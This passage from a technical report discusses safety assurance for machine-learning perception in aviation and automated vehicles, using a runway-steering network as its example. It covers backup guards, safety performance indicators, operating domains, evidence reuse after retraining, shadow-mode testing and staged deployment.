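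They compare eight arrangements of networks and guards. Every arrangement they consider strongly assured includes a backup guard that engineers have built and verified by conventional means. They rate an arrangement as only weakly assured if it combines several diverse perception systems into a single picture of the world and has no such backup. The three-camera system has no backup guard, and its three networks may not be very diverse.

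A self-driving car is difficult to guard in this way because pedestrians can be anywhere, and conventional software cannot reliably recognise them. A runway is easier because it stays in one place. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must remain inside a fixed volume of airspace, a limit that a conventional navigation system can check and enforce. A similar guard for the runway could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a surveyed map of the runway's edges, and brake or steer if the aircraft came too close to one. Darkness, fresh tar and hidden markings would not affect this guard.

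Such a guard could lose the satellite signal or use an outdated map. If its position estimate were off by several metres, it might intervene too late or when nothing was wrong. A more accurate guard would have fewer of these problems, but if it knew the position to within a few centimetres, it could steer the aircraft by itself and the networks would add little. The combination makes most sense when the guard is too coarse for smooth steering but accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the runway.

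With a guard, the networks' combined failure rate no longer has to be as low as 10⁻⁹. Suppose the networks cause dangerous steering on one landing in 100,000, and the guard fails on one in 10,000 of those landings. The combined rate is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. The guard's failure rate has to hold for the landings on which the networks fail, because a storm might affect both. About 30,000 failure-free tests on such landings would support that rate at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could add evidence from the guard's design, which they can inspect in ways they cannot inspect a network.

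This would then be a much better example of downstream mitigation for C2. A requirement to keep the aircraft within the surveyed edges, whatever the networks report, covers cases where the networks agree on a wrong answer as well as cases where they disagree. The applicant would still need representative images to estimate how often the guard must intervene, but an error in that estimate would be less dangerous. If the networks failed ten times as often as expected, the combined rate in this example would rise to 10⁻⁸, provided the guard remained as reliable on the additional landings where it was needed.

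## Keeping the premises true after deployment

An assurance argument is based on a component as engineers tested it, in conditions as they understood them at the time. An airline might then fly the runway system for twenty years, while the runways, cameras, airports and network all change, and each kind of change makes a different premise false.

| Change after approval | Premise that becomes false | Sign of the change |
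|---|---|---|
| The environment drifts, for example because the airline adds more night flights | The inputs in service still follow the profile that the tests came from (T5) | Flight records show more night landings, or the filter blocks more images |
| A mechanic fits a newer type of camera | Images reach the network as they did in the tests | The filter's rejection rate jumps after the repair, or one camera starts to disagree with the others |
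| The airline uses an airport that the design description does not cover | Every input in service lies in the region that the evidence covers (V2) | A comparison of the airport with the description, ideally before the first landing |
| The developers retrain the network | The model in service is the model they tested (T4) | A new version number, and failures on cases that the old version handled |

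Reinstalling old software does not reverse every change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of fitting a robot with a new gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that a software rollback cannot restore. A new lens could invalidate the runway network's behaviour in the same way.

Design-time assurance ends when the applicant has shown that the risk is low enough and the regulator approves the system. Assurance in service has to show that the risk is still no higher than the regulator accepted. Burton and McDermid point out that an argument can also become invalid because society's view of tolerable risk changes.

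*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates three tasks after deployment. Monitoring detects a mismatch, adaptation changes the model, and assurance renewal determines whether the changed system can keep its earlier safety claim. If developers retrain the runway network until it works on wet concrete, they have adapted it but have not yet shown that it still works on dry concrete.

### Safety performance indicators

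A safety performance indicator compares a measurement from service with a limit and ties the result to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators. Aviation was already using them, although the Flight Safety Foundation found that organisations define and use them in very different ways.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as aircraft leaving the runway, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm. For the runway system, leading indicators could include blocked images, disagreements between cameras, or interventions by a guard that uses the known positions of the runway's edges. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

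In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai give an example of a lagging indicator for taxiing aircraft: no more than one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Chance strongly affects this count. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, two or more overruns will occur in 26 per cent of sets of a million operations. If the true rate is twice as high, the count will stay within the limit 41 per cent of the time.

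In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) treat a breach of an indicator's limit as proof that the claim is false, but accept that the claim can also be false without a breach. A breach does not prove that a claim about a rate is false, because chance alone can cause one even when the claim is true.

Denney and Pai mainly want to detect practical drift, in which people gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. In their example, an operator wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so the system waits longer before it disengages a camera-based network that has lost the centreline. No accident follows, and the change seems harmless.

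An example with illustrative figures shows how to track the risk. The disengagement worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 per cent. In service it works in 6 of 10 cases, which lowers the combined estimate to 30 out of 42, or 71 per cent. This change and a revised estimate of how often the markings are hidden raise the calculated chance of an overrun by 49 per cent. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the calculated chance rises to about 15 times its original value, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

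With only ten cases, however, the first increase could easily be chance. A mechanism that still worked 75 per cent of the time would have about a 22 per cent chance of failing in at least four of them.

After a breach, the operator can reduce speed, restrict where the system works or ground the fleet, while the developers correct the software or the training data. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a warning may come too late for any of this, and that no set of indicators may be sufficient in an open environment. They propose further indicators to check the first set, for example by recording every loss that occurred without a prior warning from a leading indicator. Recording these losses helps improve the set, but it can reveal a gap only after a loss has occurred.

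The choice of indicator matters as much as the limit. If fresh tar misled all three runway networks in the same way, the guard would intervene more often even though the networks disagreed no more than before.

### The target operating domain

The ODD describes where a system is designed to work, while the target operating domain describes where someone will actually use it. The British standards body BSI (2023) notes that the target domain may contain conditions outside the ODD. For example, the runway network's ODD might specify dry concrete in daylight, while the target domain is a particular airport where it often rains in the afternoon.

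HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends specifying the actual route or area in the target domain. Under this recommendation, developers could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. A difference between the places that engineers overlook, such as a slightly different line marking or an object that reflects radar unusually, might change the vehicle's behaviour.

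Specifying the location also makes testing more manageable. On a fixed route, the bends, junctions and lane widths stay the same, so testers only have to vary conditions such as traffic and weather. This is also a reason to approve the runway network one airport at a time.

Some people HORIBA MIRA consulted objected that this would make it hard to expand a service. The report responds that good results in similar places can reduce, but not eliminate, the testing needed at a new one. It also recommends reassessing an approved place when roadworks, wear or the seasons change it.

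*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how strongly earlier results support a safety claim after operating conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through a winter without failure and will now drive through summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts out 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 in each season, and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001 in summer.

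In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The published confidence figures seem slightly too high. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a minimum confidence of 84.4 per cent, but beliefs that meet all its conditions can give 82.7 per cent. After a similar recalculation, the winter evidence still replaces fewer than 200 summer scenarios. The method also assumes that the car itself has not changed, so it doesn't yet apply to a retrained model.

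### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS to keep failure estimates up to date with evidence from service. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers choose a few features of the environment and divide the ODD into every combination of them. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations.
2. For each component, they write a contract with a probabilistic guarantee for each situation, such as how likely a detector is to find a pedestrian on a rainy night.
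3. The component runs in shadow mode, which means that it processes real inputs but controls nothing. Someone records whether each output was right.
4. Each result updates the guarantee for the situation in which it occurred. If the system is 80 per cent sure that it was raining, 0.8 of the result counts towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather.
5. The method weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs, which gives an overall estimate for the component.

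Each guarantee has three parts that add up to 1:

```
belief      = successes / (successes + failures + 2)
disbelief   = failures  / (successes + failures + 2)
uncertainty = 2         / (successes + failures + 2)

estimated success rate = belief + 0.5 × uncertainty
```

The 0.5 is a starting assumption, which matters less as results accumulate.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then applied the method to the detector whose weakness in fog had disappeared in its overall average, using labelled photographs from a public driving dataset:

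| Object and situation | Found | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| People, clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| People, rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |
| Trucks, foggy night | 0 of 1 | 33.3% | 0.667 |

The last estimate, 33 per cent, depends almost entirely on the starting assumption of 0.5. An assumption of 0.1 would lower the estimate to 7 per cent, and 0.9 would raise it to 60 per cent, so a regulator should not read the 33 per cent as a measured success rate.

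Neither experiment used data from service, because the shadow mode existed only in the simulation. The method also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so it would react slowly to drift in service. Suppose a new camera cut the detector's true success rate on clear days from 65 to 40 per cent. After another 1,000 people, the estimate would still be about 60 per cent, and its stated uncertainty would have fallen. Herd and colleagues plan to add a way of discounting old results.

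The other weakness is how step 4 splits the results. Suppose a detector fails on 10 per cent of dry scenes and 50 per cent of rainy ones, and the system always judges the chance of rain to be 20 per cent. The estimated failure rates for dry and rainy scenes would then both approach 18 per cent, hiding the difference that CUBICS should reveal. The system needs a reliable way to recognise the situation, such as a rain sensor.

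### What survives retraining

If monitoring shows that the network no longer performs well enough, the developers may retrain it. In principle, they would then have to rebuild the whole safety case. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose redoing only the parts that the change affects.

Before deployment, developers build a safety case with the AMLAS method and check its assumptions and context for anything that would invalidate the argument if it changed. They then create a monitor for each one they find. For example, if the argument depends on a vehicle encountering a certain kind of object once in ten hours, a monitor can count how often the classifier reports one. If the training data for a speech recogniser contained only adult voices, a monitor can detect children's voices.

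Some monitors can check the model's answers without direct access to the correct ones. For example, a 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway, so if satellite positioning places the car on a motorway, a reported 30 mph limit is probably a false detection.

When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how it affects the safety case. They may be able to restrict the system's use instead of changing the model. If they retrain, they choose a method that limits the new assurance work, such as transfer learning, in which developers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the rest.

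Picardi and colleagues suggest that evidence about old data and frozen layers may remain valid, while new data need new evidence. Suppose developers add images of wet runways and retrain part of the runway network. Applied to that case, the idea might work like this:

| Part of the argument | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Keep, unless the problem was a wrong requirement |
| Label checks on the old images | Keep |
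| Source, labels and coverage of the wet-runway images | Provide new evidence |
| Test results and proofs for the network | Repeat |
| Tests on the aircraft's hardware | Repeat |
| Design evidence for the conventional guard | Keep |
| The guard's failure rate when the networks fail | Check again, because the new network may fail on different landings |
| Monitors and their limits | Review |

Retraining only part of a network can still invalidate its earlier test results. The runway network has roughly 2,300 adjustable numbers, of which only 18 are in the last layer. If developers froze the other layers and retrained only this one, more than 99 per cent of the numbers would stay the same. But the 18 in the last layer affect both outputs for every image, so the old test results would no longer apply, even on dry runways. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy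 for assuring such partly retrained models.

An update can improve a network's average performance and still introduce new failures. Suppose the old network failed on 30 of 3,000 test images and the new one fails on 20. If the old network handled 15 of those 20 correctly, the update has introduced 15 failures. Developers therefore need to compare the versions image by image.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that calculates a set of weight settings that all meet a given specification, then restricts retraining to that set. This could preserve more of the original assurance argument, but the guarantees are probabilistic and cover only what the specification includes.

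### Learning from people's exposure

A serious objection to learning from service is that it exposes people to the system before anyone has established the premise. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the problem as circular, because developers need high confidence to justify deployment but can get enough data for it only by deploying. For example, ten million miles of road tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a given event that occurs once in 100 million miles.

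Koopman and Wagner argue that developers must have good evidence to expect acceptable safety before they deploy anything. Developers can then start with a small pilot service and investigate every near miss, without waiting for crashes. Koopman and Wagner also warn against setting low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the problems. This policy is reasonable, but it accepts more uncertainty at the start, and people near the vehicle bear the consequences if the expectation of safety was wrong.

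Running the network without letting it control the aircraft avoids most of that risk. A pilot could land the aircraft while the runway network made estimates that did not affect the landing, and engineers could later compare those estimates with the aircraft's recorded position. A hundred aircraft each making four landings a day would produce the 2,995 landings needed to support a failure limit of 0.001 in about eight days, but eight days in June would include no landings in snow.

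Shadow mode can also reveal faults in updates. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tests software upgrades for embodied agents such as robots, reports that shadow mode found about 25 problems per run that isolated tests had missed.

Running a monitor without giving it control also makes the results easier to judge. As Salako and Muhammad explain, a safe outcome after a monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary, because the intervention changed what happened next. If the monitor has no control, engineers can see what happens without its intervention.

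However, shadow mode cannot show how a component behaves when its own errors affect its next inputs. Pilots usually keep an aircraft close to the centreline, so the runway network would rarely receive images taken from five metres to one side of it. If the network were steering, one bad estimate could move the aircraft that far off the centreline.

Someone therefore has to give the component control eventually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting the scale of operation at first and extending it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. How well this works depends on the evidence available before operation begins.

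Suppose there is none, and a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving about another ten hours. If it does, the next stage can be slightly longer with the same chance of survival. Each stage looks acceptable, but reaching a million hours this way takes nearly 700 stages, and the chance of getting there without a failure is only one in 1,000.

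Limited release can thus keep each stage's risk low while the total risk becomes very high. Strong evidence from design and testing reduces that total, and a guard reduces the harm from a failure. For the runway network, a first stage might allow landings at one surveyed airport, in daylight, with a pilot ready to take over and the guard switched on.
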